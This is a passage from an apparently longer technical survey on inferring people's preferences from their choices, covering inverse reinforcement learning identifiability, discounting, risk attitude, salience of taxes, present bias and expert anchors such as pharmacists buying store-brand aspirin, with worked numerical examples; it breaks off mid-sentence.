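An observer who can set the dynamics freely needs few environments to learn a demonstrator's rewards. Amin and Singh (2016) show in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the number needed to learn every state's reward to within ε grows only as log(|S|/ε), where |S| is the number of states. They assume that the demonstrator always takes the best action and that the reward depends only on the state.

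The method has two stages. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the demonstrator choose which state in each pair to remain in. A single environment can contain all the pairs, so each round halves the candidates for the best state. A similar elimination process finds the worst. The observer then gives these two states rewards of 1 and 0. In every other state, the demonstrator can either stay for good or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability q and otherwise to the worst. Someone who stays values the state at q or more. Raising or lowering q and offering the choice again halves the range of possible values each time, and one environment can again test all the states. With 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, the three searches take about seven environments each, or roughly 20 altogether.

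Nobody can rearrange a real person's world so freely, so Amin and Singh also consider an observer who has a fixed set of environments and picks the one guaranteed to rule out the most possible rewards. They prove that the number of environments this rule needs is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible strategy's. They tested it on simulated 10×10 mazes in which the observer could place the walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest nothing. The best method that used a single maze still misjudged the value of some square by more than 5.

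Mazes also show that these methods depend on knowing how the person plans. Suppose someone walks to a prize four steps away when a better one is eleven steps away. The better prize takes seven more steps, so if the person discounts rewards by a factor of γ per step, the nearer prize must be worth at least γ⁷ times as much as the better one. That is 21% if γ = 0.8 but 48% if γ = 0.9, and an observer who doesn't know γ can't tell which minimum applies. The gambles have a similar weakness, since they measure rewards correctly only if the demonstrator treats a 70% chance as a 70% chance.

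### Scale and sign stay hidden in every environment

If β is unknown, no number of environments can separate it from the scale of the reward. To see why, take someone with reward R and inverse temperature β. In environment i, their values satisfy

Qᵢ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ Tᵢ(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′), where Vᵢ(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Qᵢ(s, a)).

Now multiply R by any number c other than zero, and divide β by c. Multiplying every Qᵢ and Vᵢ by c solves the new equations, because

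(c/β) ln Σ exp((β/c) · c Qᵢ(s, a)) = c Vᵢ(s).

These equations have only one solution when γ is below 1, so cQᵢ and cVᵢ are the person's new values. The person's choices depend only on β times Q, which is now (β/c) · cQᵢ = βQᵢ, so every choice probability stays the same. This is true in every environment, and therefore in any collection of them.

If c is −1, the reward and β both change sign, so the same proof covers the sign flip. Changing the environment also can't rule out the flip for planners that don't use Boltzmann choice, because the negative planner from the first section matches the original in every environment.

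In the bridge example, the observer avoided both problems by assuming that β was 1. If they assumed only that β was positive, they could still tell that the person likes the park, but not how much. A toll of known size on the bridge would supply both the scale and the sign, as long as the person would rather keep their money. But a toll is a known reward, so this is a form of calibration.

The observer also has to assume that β stays the same when the environment changes. Suppose the closures annoy the walker, who then chooses more carelessly, so that β falls from 1 to 0.5. The walker now chooses the park 58% of the time instead of 66%, and 58% is exactly what the observer expects from someone who likes the park.

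### When the discount factor can be recovered

With one environment and no other information about the reward, any discount factor γ fits the observed behavior, because Cao and colleagues' formula gives a matching reward for every value of γ.

In the bridge example, two environments are not enough to determine γ. The 62% and 58% fit a person with γ = 0.5 who gets a reward of 1 from each hour in the park. They fit a more patient person with γ = 0.9 equally well. This person gets 2.04 from each hour in the park but dislikes choosing it, which subtracts 1.33 from the reward each time. Permanently closing the bridge distinguishes the two, because the choice then has no effect on where the person ends up and only its immediate reward matters. The person with γ = 0.5, who minds neither option, then chooses the park half the time, while the more patient person chooses it 21% of the time. Only γ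 = 0.5 fits all three environments.

Economists can often study only one environment, so they look within it for situations that have the same immediate reward but different future consequences. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, describe an example from American prescription insurance. Patients paid 25% of the cost of their drugs until their total spending for the year reached $2,510, and then paid the full cost until it reached $5,726. A patient who ignores the future cuts back only after passing $2,510, while one who plans ahead cuts back earlier if they are close to that limit late in the year. If a prescription is equally useful to patients well below the limit and those just below it, any difference in how often they fill it comes from concern about the future.

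Abbring and Daljord call this type of assumption an exclusion restriction. They show that one such restriction usually leaves a short list of possible discount factors, even when the reward for one of the options is known in every state. Many researchers had thought that one was enough to determine the discount factor. The list could be infinite only if the candidates cluster near 1. In one of their examples, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 explain the same choices. A weak response to a change in the future can mean that people care little about a large difference or that they care a lot about a small one, and the size of the difference depends on the discount factor.

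The restriction does give a single answer in some problems. Suppose that after choosing either of two options, a person could take a standard action that wipes out the effect of the choice. For example, replacing a machine makes it irrelevant how well the owner looked after the old one. If one such action is enough, only one discount factor fits. If it takes several in a row, the number of discount factors that fit is at most the number of actions. People who give extra weight to the present have two unknown discount parameters, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that separating them requires at least two exclusion restrictions.

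Observing demonstrators with different planning horizons can also help. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, simulated several demonstrators who shared a reward and an environment but had different, unknown discount factors. For each combination of discount factors on a fine grid, they checked whether any reward could explain all the demonstrators' behaviour. With two demonstrators in the simplest environment, they found such a reward for every combination, and it differed from one combination to the next. About 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks. With three demonstrators, only the true discount factors allowed such a reward, in all three environments tested. Each extra demonstrator adds |S||A| equations but only |S| unknown values, so wrong discount factors soon lead to contradictions.

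These checks used exact choice probabilities. For demonstrators who always took the best action, Yao and colleagues' algorithm ranked the discount factors correctly but did not recover their values. Noise helps because how often someone chooses an option shows how strongly they prefer it, while a perfect chooser shows only which option is better. The results in this section therefore also depend on the choice formula being right. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people do not follow this idealised model. They extend their theorems to a wider family of formulas, but the observer still has to know which one applies.

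### Mistaken beliefs need a rule

Changing the dynamics affects a person's choices only if it changes what they believe. Suppose the person who likes the park hasn't heard that the bridge is now closed half the time. They still expect to get across, so they keep choosing the park 62% of the time. An observer who assumes the person knows about the closures will put 62% into both sides of the equations and get a reward of 0 for being in the park and 0.5 for choosing it. The observer will wrongly conclude that the person has no interest in the park, and can't detect the mistake from the data, because the rank condition holds and the equations can be solved.

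If a person's beliefs can be wrong in a different way in every environment, new environments do not help much, because each one adds a new set of unknown beliefs. The observer needs a rule that connects what the person believes to what is true. Abbring and Daljord use the simplest rule, that people's expectations are correct. Reddy and colleagues, in the experiments described earlier, assumed that a person had the same mistaken beliefs on every task.

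A rule can also include an unknown parameter. Suppose the person updates their beliefs only partly, so that the chance they give of getting across is

w + (1 − w) × (the true chance).

Someone with w = 0 knows the facts, and someone with w = 1 thinks the bridge is always open. If β and γ are known, and w is below 1 and the same throughout, we can recover both w and the reward by observing the person with the bridge open, half closed and permanently closed. Someone who likes the park and has w = 0.5 would choose it 62%, 61% and 58% of the time, respectively.

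Behaviour may fit several rules, however, and the observer has to choose the right one. Imagine someone who dislikes the park and believes that setting out will keep them at home and that staying at home will take them to the park. Whether the bridge is open, half closed or permanently closed, this person behaves exactly like someone who likes the park and understands the options. Nobody would keep such a belief for long after seeing where they ended up, but an observer who rules out this explanation for that reason is assuming something about how people learn.

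### Risk attitude when the reward is known

Even if the reward is known, a person's behaviour in one environment may not show how they feel about risk. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) models someone who collects rewards over several steps and maximises the expected value of U(total reward), where U is an increasing function called the utility. If U is a straight line, the person cares only about the average total. If U flattens at higher totals, they avoid risk.

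Suppose a person takes €50 for certain over an even chance of €150 or nothing. Let U be the person's utility, with U(0) = 0 and U(150) = 1. The choice implies that U(50) is at least 0.5. A risk-neutral person would have U(50) = 1/3, so this person is risk-averse. But U(50) could be 0.55 or 0.9. If the chance of winning €150 rises to 70%, a person with U(50) = 0.55 takes the gamble and a person with U(50) = 0.9 still refuses it. An observer can find U(50) by varying the chance until the person switches, but has to change the payments to find U(100).

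Lazzati and Metelli prove that this problem can arise for each of the main uses of an inferred utility. They construct cases where two utilities both fit a person's behaviour in one environment but have no optimal policy in common once the dynamics change, or once the reward changes. In another case, a policy can be almost optimal under one of the fitting utilities and fall at least 1 short of optimal under the other, on a scale where the reward per step is at most 1. The two utilities can also assign a given policy values that differ by 1. If the environment is deterministic, U has no effect on behaviour, so the observer learns nothing about U.

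They also prove that if the observer knows all the optimal policies for every possible dynamics and reward, only one utility fits. This holds when there are at least three states, two actions and two steps. The result shows that varied environments can solve the problem in principle, but not how many a real observer would need. It also assumes that the person judges probabilities correctly and prefers more reward to less, so it does not address the sign flip.

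To see whether people behave as the model predicts, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a small five-step game with money as the reward. The participants gave an answer for each position, step and amount already won. Ten of them made choices that depended on how much they had won. In standard models of inverse reinforcement learning, past winnings don't affect the next choice, but with a curved utility they can. For example, someone who already has €1,000 may accept a gamble they would refuse with nothing.

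This is weak evidence for the particular model, because the questions were hypothetical and inconsistent answers would also make choices seem to depend on past winnings. The participants answered questions about only one environment, so the study did not test whether several environments determine a person's utility. When Lazzati and Metelli fitted utilities to the answers, their algorithm worked best with very large steps, which they attribute to the large number of utilities that fit. In simulations with several environments, much smaller steps could work better, as expected if fewer utilities fit.

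The table lists what an observer can learn about each unknown by varying the dynamics.

| Unknown | Do varied dynamics reveal it? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, with the planner known | Yes, up to a constant | Two environments with rank 2\|S\| − 1, and no variable that evolves independently of everything else |
| β and the scale of the reward | Only their product | Separating them takes a reward of known size |
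| Sign of the reward | No | The observer must assume that β is positive, or use a known reward |
| Discount factor | Often | Enough different environments, or situations known to have the same immediate reward |
| Beliefs about the dynamics | Only in some cases | A known rule connects beliefs to the true dynamics, with few unknown parameters |
| Risk attitude, with the reward known | Yes, in principle | Many environments that vary both the odds and the payments |

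## What changing the options reveals

A toll on the bridge raises the cost of one option by a known amount, however much the person likes the park. Changes that should make no difference to the person are also useful. If someone's choice depends on the order of a list, the observer can detect a bias without knowing the person's reward.

Suppose a traveller regularly books one of two hotels, A and B, through a website. Let u be the unknown amount by which they value a night at A above a night at B, and let bᵢ be the push towards A that comes from the layout of page i. Under Boltzmann choice, the log-odds of booking A are

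β(u + bᵢ).

Subtracting the log-odds on one page from those on another cancels u and leaves β(b₁ − b₂). Suppose the traveller books A 73% of the time when A heads the list and 50% of the time when B does. The log-odds are 1 and 0, so the difference is 1. If raising A's price by €1 also lowers the chance of booking A from 73% to 50%, then β is 1 per euro, and the top position has the same effect as a €1 discount.

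### Attention to a tax

American shops usually add sales tax at the till, so customers pay more than the price on the shelf. A dollar of tax costs them exactly as much as a dollar of price. Let p be the shelf price, t the tax, and θ the share of the tax that a customer takes into account. If the customer values the product at u, the log-odds of buying it are

β(u − p − θt).

Raising the price by $1 lowers the log-odds by β, and raising the tax by $1 lowers them by βθ. Dividing the second effect by the first gives θ, whatever u and β are.

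Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, estimated this ratio from sales at a supermarket in Northern California, where the tax was 7.375%. For three weeks in early 2006, they added tags showing the price with tax to about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants. They compared sales of these products with those of other toiletries in the same aisle, and with sales in two similar stores nearby.

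Weekly sales in the average tagged category fell by 1.30 units from their earlier level, while sales in the untagged categories rose by 0.84, a relative fall of 2.14. In the two other stores, the same comparison gave a rise of 0.06. The tags therefore seem to have reduced sales by 2.20 units out of about 29, or 7.6%.

The tags make customers count the part of the tax they had been ignoring, which is 1 − θ of it. Chetty and colleagues estimated that a 1% price rise reduced sales of such products by 1.59%, so

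7.6 = (1 − θ) × 1.59 × 7.375,

which gives θ ≈ 0.35. A 10% tax therefore reduced sales about as much as a 3.5% price rise.

This estimate is rough. Another version of the analysis, which uses percentage changes in sales, gives a fall of 10.1%, and θ would then be about 0.14. An earlier study of similar products at the same chain found that a 1% price rise reduced sales by 1% to 1.5%. If the reduction were 1%, θ would be about zero. Hundreds of new tags may also have put customers off for reasons unrelated to tax.

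Chetty and colleagues therefore looked at beer as well, using changes in state taxes between 1970 and 2003. Shops include the excise tax on beer in the posted price but add the sales tax at the till. When the excise tax raised the price of beer by 1%, people drank 0.87% less, but when the sales tax did so, they drank only 0.20% less. Part of this gap is expected, because the sales tax also raises the price of about 40% of the other things people buy. Correcting for that raises the 0.20% to 0.33% and gives a θ of 0.38. The average θ across all versions of the analysis was only 0.06. The evidence that people underreact to the less visible tax is much stronger than the evidence on how much they underreact.

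Customers knew about the tax but mostly left it out when shopping. Their behavior alone doesn't show this, because customers who didn't know about the tax would behave in the same way. But when the researchers questioned 91 people entering the supermarket, three-quarters gave the tax rate to within half a percentage point, and the typical person knew the tax status of seven out of eight products.

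An observer can use θ to correct an inferred value. Suppose a customer is just willing to buy a deodorant with a shelf price of $10 and a tax of 74 cents. If θ is 0.35, the customer acts as if the deodorant costs $10.26, so it is worth $10.26 to them. An observer who assumed full attention would infer $10.74. The correction is the same whether the customer is careless or has sensibly decided that the tax isn't worth working out. Chetty and colleagues calculate that the loss from ignoring a tax is small, about $5 for someone who spends $1,000 on a product taxed at 10%. However, their θ describes customers as a group. It could be 0.35 because everyone counts about a third of the tax, or because about a third of customers count all of it and the rest count none. To correct the inferred value for one customer, the observer would need to see how that customer responds to both prices and taxes.

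### A tempting shop on the route

Adding or removing an option can show what kind of bias a person has. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, study a simulated diner who walks across a map to find somewhere to eat. The diner discounts hyperbolically, like two of the demonstrators in Shah and colleagues' simulations, and is either naive about future temptation or sophisticated enough to plan around it. The same distinction applies to other kinds of changing preference. *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models* (2023) defines both types without assuming a particular discount curve.

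In a numerical version of the map, a meal d steps away gets a weight of 1/(1 + d). The diner values a meal at the vegetarian café at 11 and a doughnut at 5. The café is six steps from the start by a short route and seven by a long one. The short route passes a doughnut shop after four steps. Another shop selling the same doughnuts is three steps from the start, on neither route.

At the start, the café is worth 11/7 ≈ 1.57 by the short route and 11/8 ≈ 1.38 by the long one. The nearby doughnut is worth 5/4 = 1.25, and the one on the short route is worth 5/5 = 1. The naive diner sets off for the café by the short route. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 5 and the café, two steps further on, is worth 11/3 ≈ 3.67, so the diner stops for a doughnut. The sophisticated diner foresees that the short route would lead to a doughnut worth 1 at the start, so they take the long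 route to the café.

| Diner | Everything open | Long route closed | Doughnut shop on short route closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, prefers the café | Café, short route | Café, short route | Café, short route |
| Unbiased, prefers doughnuts | Nearby doughnut shop | Nearby doughnut shop | Nearby doughnut shop |
| Naive | Doughnut shop on short route | Doughnut shop on short route | Café, short route |
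| Sophisticated | Café, long route | Nearby doughnut shop | Café, short route |

The sophisticated diner changes route when a shop they never visit closes. An unbiased diner who knows the map would have no reason to do this, and someone who enjoys a longer walk would keep taking the long route. The naive diner is harder to identify, because a person who likes the doughnuts on the short route best, the café next and the nearby doughnuts least would make the same choices in all three situations. To tell these two apart, the observer could move the shop off the short route but keep it four steps from the start. The naive diner would then reach the café, while the other person would go to the shop.

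Evans and colleagues compute a joint posterior over the diner's preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise from one or a few walks, without systematically varying the map in this way. In one example, the diner eats doughnuts on two trips and takes the long route to the café on a third. The posterior probability that the diner prefers the café is 0.59. A model that doesn't allow preferences to change instead infers that the diner prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise.

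The researchers showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% judged that the diner preferred the café. This is weak support, because an even split is within the 7-point margin of error. In another experiment, 120 people knew that the diner was familiar with the area and had twice gone straight to the café before. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for the naive route, and avoiding temptation as the best for the sophisticated route.

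People who had none of this background more often suggested that the diner didn't know a closer shop was open, or liked one shop's doughnuts better. The model also ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation. Both people and the model therefore need more evidence than a single walk to choose between these explanations. The model's agreement with human judges shows that it interprets behaviour as people do, but not that either is right about the diner.

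### Why uncertain decisions reveal more

Some choices reveal little because almost everyone would make them. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, use the example of an emergency doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability that the patient is having one. Treating a healthy patient has a cost of c, and failing to treat a sick one has a cost of 1 − c, where c is between 0 and 1. The expected cost of treating is (1 − q)c and the expected cost of not treating is q(1 − c), so the doctor should treat when

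q(1 − c) ≥ (1 − q)c, which simplifies to q ≥ c.

If the tests always gave a definite answer, q would be 0 or 1, and every doctor would treat the sick and send the healthy home, so we could not infer c from their decisions. When cases are uncertain, a doctor who treats at a probability of 22% but not at 18% must have a c between those two numbers.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can find c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

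ln(2/δ) / (p ε) decisions,

where p measures how common cases near the doctor's threshold are. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the observer needs about 740. The researchers also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

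Uncertain cases can also reveal some mistakes. Suppose a patient's full record implies a 30% chance of a heart attack, but blood pressure and heart rate alone imply 10%. A doctor with c = 0.2 who looks only at those two measurements will send the patient home. An observer who thinks the doctor used the full record will wrongly conclude that c is above 0.3. If the observer knows which measurements the doctor used, they can recompute the probabilities and find c from as few decisions as before.

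If they don't know, they can compare patients who differ only in one respect, for example the result of a heart scan. A doctor who never treats such patients differently is probably ignoring the scan. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can still find c in this case under an additional technical condition, but halving the error may take four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. The same approach can test whether a doctor uses a different threshold for patients without insurance.

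These results assume that the doctor's decisions contain no random errors. Under Boltzmann choice, even clear cases would reveal c, because the doctor would make the less harmful mistake more often. But competent doctors make so few mistakes in clear cases that learning c this way would take an enormous amount of data. The results also assume that the doctor weighs probabilities correctly, which is a more serious limitation. A doctor with c = 0.25 who treats every probability as its square, like the bidder in the earlier auction example, will wait until q reaches 0.5, and the observer will conclude that c = 0.5.

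### Options the person never considered

All these comparisons assume the observer knows which options the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf, but the shopper doesn't notice it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

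Suppose the robot is considering two rewards. The flashy packet is better by 2 under the first, and the plain packet is better by 2 under the second. With β = 1, each purchase of the flashy packet is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely under the first reward as under the second, so three purchases shift the odds toward the first by a factor of about 400. But if the shopper never saw the plain packet, they would have bought the flashy one under either reward, and the purchases are not evidence for either. A robot that wrongly assumes the shopper saw both packets will still become more confident in the first reward with each purchase.

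Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across grids that contained lava. They varied which routes the person could choose from and which routes the robot assumed were available, then measured how much reward the robot lost when its assumption was wrong. In most cases it lost nothing, because it still found an equally good route.

The worst losses came when the person could not choose the best route, the robot assumed they could, and the person also had options the robot left out. The average loss in these cases was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7, while the average in the other types of case was at most 0.23. For example, a person might have only two routes, both long and full of lava, and pick the slightly better one. If the robot leaves out the worse route and assumes that several short, safe routes were available, the person's choice looks like the worst one possible.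 The robot then concludes that the person wants long routes and lava, when they actually want to avoid both.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should assume a large option set, since this makes the worst type of error less likely. Their own examples show that this can still go badly wrong. The robot in the peanut example fails because its assumed set is too large. The same thing happens in their simulation of a realistic bias, where the person considers only routes that end at the goal, but the robot assumes they also considered a safer route that ends elsewhere. The loss in that case was 0.67.

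A better remedy is to change what the person notices. If the shopper switches to the plain packet when the two are side by side, they probably hadn't noticed the plain one before. If they still buy the flashy one, the robot has much better evidence that they like it.

### Questions about neglected features

People can also see every option but overlook some of the differences between them. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot asks about features that a person neglected when demonstrating a task. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot shows the person two possible movements and asks which is better. The method builds on *Robots That Know What to Ask*, in which the robot requests new demonstrations instead.

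Let w_l be the person's weight on feature l, φ_l the amount of that feature in a movement, and β_l the attention they give it. The log-odds of preferring movement A to movement B are

Σ β_l w_l [φ_l(A) − φ_l(B)].

Suppose distance from people and distance from the laptop both have a weight of 1. Movement A keeps the mug one unit further from people than the alternative does, but two units closer to the laptop. With a β of 1 for both features, the log-odds of choosing A are 1 − 2 = −1, so the person chooses A 27% of the time. If they consider only distance from people, the log-odds are 1 and they choose A 73% of the time. An observer who knows the laptop's weight but wrongly assumes the person considered both features will infer from the 73% that distance from people has a weight of 3.

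Merker and colleagues try to control the person's attention by having the robot say which features it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on them. The robot also discards what the demonstrations seemed to show about those features. In simulations, discarding this information alone improved performance by an average of 13% after five questions, compared with a standard method of choosing questions. In a study with 12 people, discarding the information and giving the explanations each improved the inferred rewards (p < 0.001 for both), and doing both helped more than the separate effects would suggest.

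The researchers told participants which objectives to pursue, so the study doesn't show that the robot can discover what people want for themselves. They also told the robot which features the demonstrations had neglected. Focused answers also reveal little about how to balance the neglected feature against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance with explanations rose and then declined as the robot asked more questions. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the feature the robot had mentioned. An explanation may correct an oversight, but it may also make a person give a feature more weight than they think it deserves.

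### Deciding which choice to trust

If a person chooses differently under two presentations, at least one presentation affects their choice, but the difference doesn't show which one reveals their preference. The traveller books hotel A 73% of the time when A is listed first and 50% of the time when B is. They may value A €1 more than B and be swayed only when B is first, or value the hotels equally and be swayed only when A is first. If being first helps both hotels equally, A is worth €0.50 more to them. In the formula β(u + bᵢ), adding any amount to u and subtracting it from both biases leaves every choice the same.

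The tax experiment has the same problem. The customer in the earlier example will buy the deodorant at a total cost of up to $10.74 without the new tag, but only up to $10.26 with it. Chetty and colleagues assume that people choose correctly when they can see the full price. But the choices alone are equally consistent with a customer who values the deodorant at $10.74 and overreacts when a tag draws attention to the tax.

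Evidence other than customers' choices supports their assumption. They showed students photographs of the shelves and asked what two products would cost at the till. With the ordinary tags, 18% came within 25 cents of the right total, and with the new tags 75% did. The new tags therefore correct an arithmetic error, which is a good reason to trust choices made with them. This doesn't prove that customers respond to a visible tax in exactly the right proportion.

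In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a rule for cases where nobody has such evidence. The rule counts one option as better for a person than another if they never choose the second when the first is available, under any presentation the observer accepts as relevant. By this rule, the deodorant is better for the customer than keeping any amount below $10.26 and worse than keeping any amount above $10.74. The rule doesn't rank the deodorant against amounts in between. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never ranks options in a circle, and that any other rule that never overrules a person's choices ranks fewer options.

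The rule can leave a lot undecided. Suppose someone buys strawberry jam when it is the only flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Buying nothing may be best for them, or the large display may have overwhelmed them. A person may also prefer the café in the morning but the doughnut when standing outside the shop. Some people would trust the morning choice because temptation has not yet distorted it, while others would trust the later one because the person fully appreciates the doughnut only then. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy." They allow an observer to discard suspect choices, but want the reasons stated openly and supported by evidence where possible.

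Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what an observer can learn about a population's preferences without deciding which presentation of the options is right. Suppose a company asks customers for permission to use their data, and 40% give it when the default is no, but 65% do when the default is yes. Goldin and Reck assume that people are shown one default or the other at random, that no one rejects an option because it is the default, and that anyone who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers that choice.

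Under these assumptions, the 40% who say yes against the default really want to share their data, and the 35% who say no against the default really don't. Of these 75% of customers, about 53% (40/75) prefer sharing. The other 25% accept whichever default they see. Since they might all want to share or all want to refuse, the proportion of all customers who prefer sharing is between 40% and 65%.

Extending the 53% to everyone would require assuming that people who follow the default have the same preferences as those who don't. This is often doubtful, because people with little at stake are more likely to accept a default. Goldin and Reck suggest comparing people with similar characteristics, or changing something that affects only how carefully people choose, such as time pressure. The range of 40–65% for the whole population also assumes that a default never pushes people away from the default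 option. If some customers react against defaults, the range widens to 5–100%.

For an assistant with a single user, these percentages are only a starting point. If the user is one of the people who follow the default, their choices give the assistant no reason to prefer either setting. Consistent choices can also be misleading, because comparing the two defaults does not reveal a bias that is the same under both. For example, the person with a weight of 0.6 on later payoffs takes €7 now over €10 later whichever option is the default, so an observer using this method would conclude that they prefer the €7. To detect the bias, the observer would also have to ask them while both payments are still far off. If the person then chooses the €10, the observer still has to decide which answer to believe.

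## What can be assumed to be shared between people

One person's choices may not show which of two conflicting answers to believe. Other people's choices are further evidence, as long as those people have something in common with the first. An observer can assume that people want the same things but differ in skill or bias, and then identify a beginner's mistakes by comparing the beginner with an expert. Or the observer can assume that people want different things but make the same mistakes, measure a bias in one person, and account for it when interpreting another person's choices.

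### Two people and four unknowns

Ana and Ben both buy painkillers, and the branded packet costs more than the shop's own version with the same active ingredient. Let x be the largest premium a person will pay for the brand, u what the brand is really worth to them above the shop's version, and b the amount by which they overestimate this. Then

x_Ana = u_Ana + b_Ana and x_Ben = u_Ben + b_Ben.

Ana will pay up to €0.50 extra and Ben up to €3. The observer has two observations and four unknowns.

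If Ana and Ben share tastes, the two values of u are equal and three unknowns remain. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that Ben overestimates the brand by €2.50 more than Ana does. To find all three unknowns, the observer needs one more fact, such as that Ana judges painkillers correctly. In that case, the brand is worth €0.50 to both of them, and Ben's bias is €2.50.

If they share biases instead, the same subtraction shows that the brand is worth €2.50 more to Ben than to Ana. A calibration task can now serve as the anchor. If it shows that Ana overestimates brands by €0.50, then Ben does too, and the brand is worth €2.50 to him.

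| Assumption | What the choices show | Anchor needed | Conclusion about Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tastes | Difference in bias | One person's bias | Brand worth €0.50, bias €2.50 |
| Same biases | Difference in taste | One person's bias or taste | Brand worth €2.50, bias €0.50 |

Suppose the brand costs €2 more than the shop's version. An assistant that assumes shared tastes will buy Ben the shop's version. If the brand is worth €2.50 more to him, perhaps because its coating is easier on his stomach, he loses €0.50 on every packet. An assistant that assumes shared biases will buy the brand. If advertising has misled Ben and the brand is worth only €0.50 more to him, he loses €1.50 on every packet. We can't tell from the two premiums which assistant is wrong.

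A group of people with shared tastes still needs an anchor, but one is enough for the whole group. For one product, N people provide N observations, but there are N biases and one shared value to find. With more products, the observations can outnumber the unknowns and still not determine the values. If Ana and Ben each overestimate ten brands by a fixed personal amount, the observer has 20 observations and only 12 unknowns, but adding €1 to the value of every brand and subtracting €1 from both biases leaves every observation the same.

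### Pharmacists as the anchor

In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin for $6.29 and 100 tablets of its own aspirin, with the same dose and active ingredient, for $1.99. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) studied whether people who pay the difference are making a mistake. They combined purchase records from 2004 to 2011 for a large panel of American households who scan their shopping with surveys of the shoppers' occupations and knowledge of medicines.

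The average household bought national brands for 26% of its headache remedies. Households whose main shopper was a pharmacist did so for 9%. Someone else in the household may have made some of those purchases, or the store brand may have been out of stock. Among pharmacists who lived alone, the figure was 5%, though that sample had only 22 households.

Pharmacists differ from other people in income and where they shop, so Bronnenberg and colleagues compared purchases in the same chain, region and quarter, and adjusted for income and other household characteristics. Pharmacists and physicians were still 15 percentage points more likely than people outside health care to choose the shop's own version. If the same choices would be right for everyone else, the brands' share should be about 11% rather than 26%, and more than half of branded purchases are mistakes.

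The method uses whatever value the experts place on brands, rather than assuming that brands are worthless. In most food and drink categories, the experts also pay for brands. Being a chef lowered the chance of buying a national brand by only 2% on average across 241 such categories, though the difference was 12 percentage points for salt, sugar and baking soda.

The method assumes that the true value of a brand is the same for experts and everyone else. Bronnenberg and colleagues tested this in several ways. Health professionals chose much the same active ingredients and types of pill as other people, which suggests that their tastes in medicine are not unusual. The gap between experts and other shoppers was almost as large among those who weren't currently employed, so staff discounts and free samples can't explain it. It fell from 15 points to 3 when the researchers looked only at shoppers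 who could name every active ingredient and strongly agreed that shop brands were just as safe.

This last result is weaker evidence than it appears. People who strongly believe that shop brands are safe will mostly buy them whatever their job, and this group did so 87% of the time, which left little room for a difference between occupations. The researchers also argue that any remaining difference in taste would lead them to underestimate the mistakes, because medical professionals probably care more than others about the quality of medicine. Their argument is plausible for quality but not for the comfort of a familiar name, which a pharmacist may not feel.

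The placebo effect is a harder problem, and Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge it. If Ben's headache goes away faster because he believes in the brand, the brand is worth more to him than to a pharmacist. Teaching him what pharmacists know would take that benefit away. His choice depends on a false belief, but it may still be the best choice for him.

An expert in one field may also be no use as an anchor in another. Health professionals were no more likely than other people to buy store-brand salt or sugar. Chefs did buy store-brand headache remedies more often than other people, by 11 percentage points, so some of their knowledge or thrift seems to carry over. An observer who wants to correct choices about careers or friendships would have to say who the experts are, and people disagree about that far more than about who is an expert on aspirin.

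Even where it is obvious who the experts are, the comparison shows only that people as a group buy branded products too often. To find out how much a brand is worth, the observer has to see the price at which the experts switch. Bronnenberg and colleagues instead make assumptions about how demand responds to prices. They estimate that, at current prices, making everyone as well informed as a pharmacist or physician would benefit consumers by 4% of what they spend on headache remedies. Neither the comparison nor the estimate identifies which branded purchases are mistakes, so an assistant that shops for Ben alone still has to guess whether he is typical.

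### Estimating skill without naming an expert

Often nobody knows in advance which demonstrators are good. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) try to work this out from the demonstrations. They assume a shared reward with weights θ on the features of each action. Demonstrator i has a personal deviation εᵢ from these weights, so they pursue θ + εᵢ, and they choose actions with inverse temperature βᵢ. The method looks for the θ, εᵢ and βᵢ that make everyone's behaviour most likely.

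An observer who treats all the demonstrations as the work of one expert ends up with a policy that earns only what the average demonstrator earns, as Beliaev and Pedarsani prove. Separating the demonstrators allows the observer to do better, but it doesn't determine the shared reward. Behaviour depends only on the products

βᵢ(θ + εᵢ),

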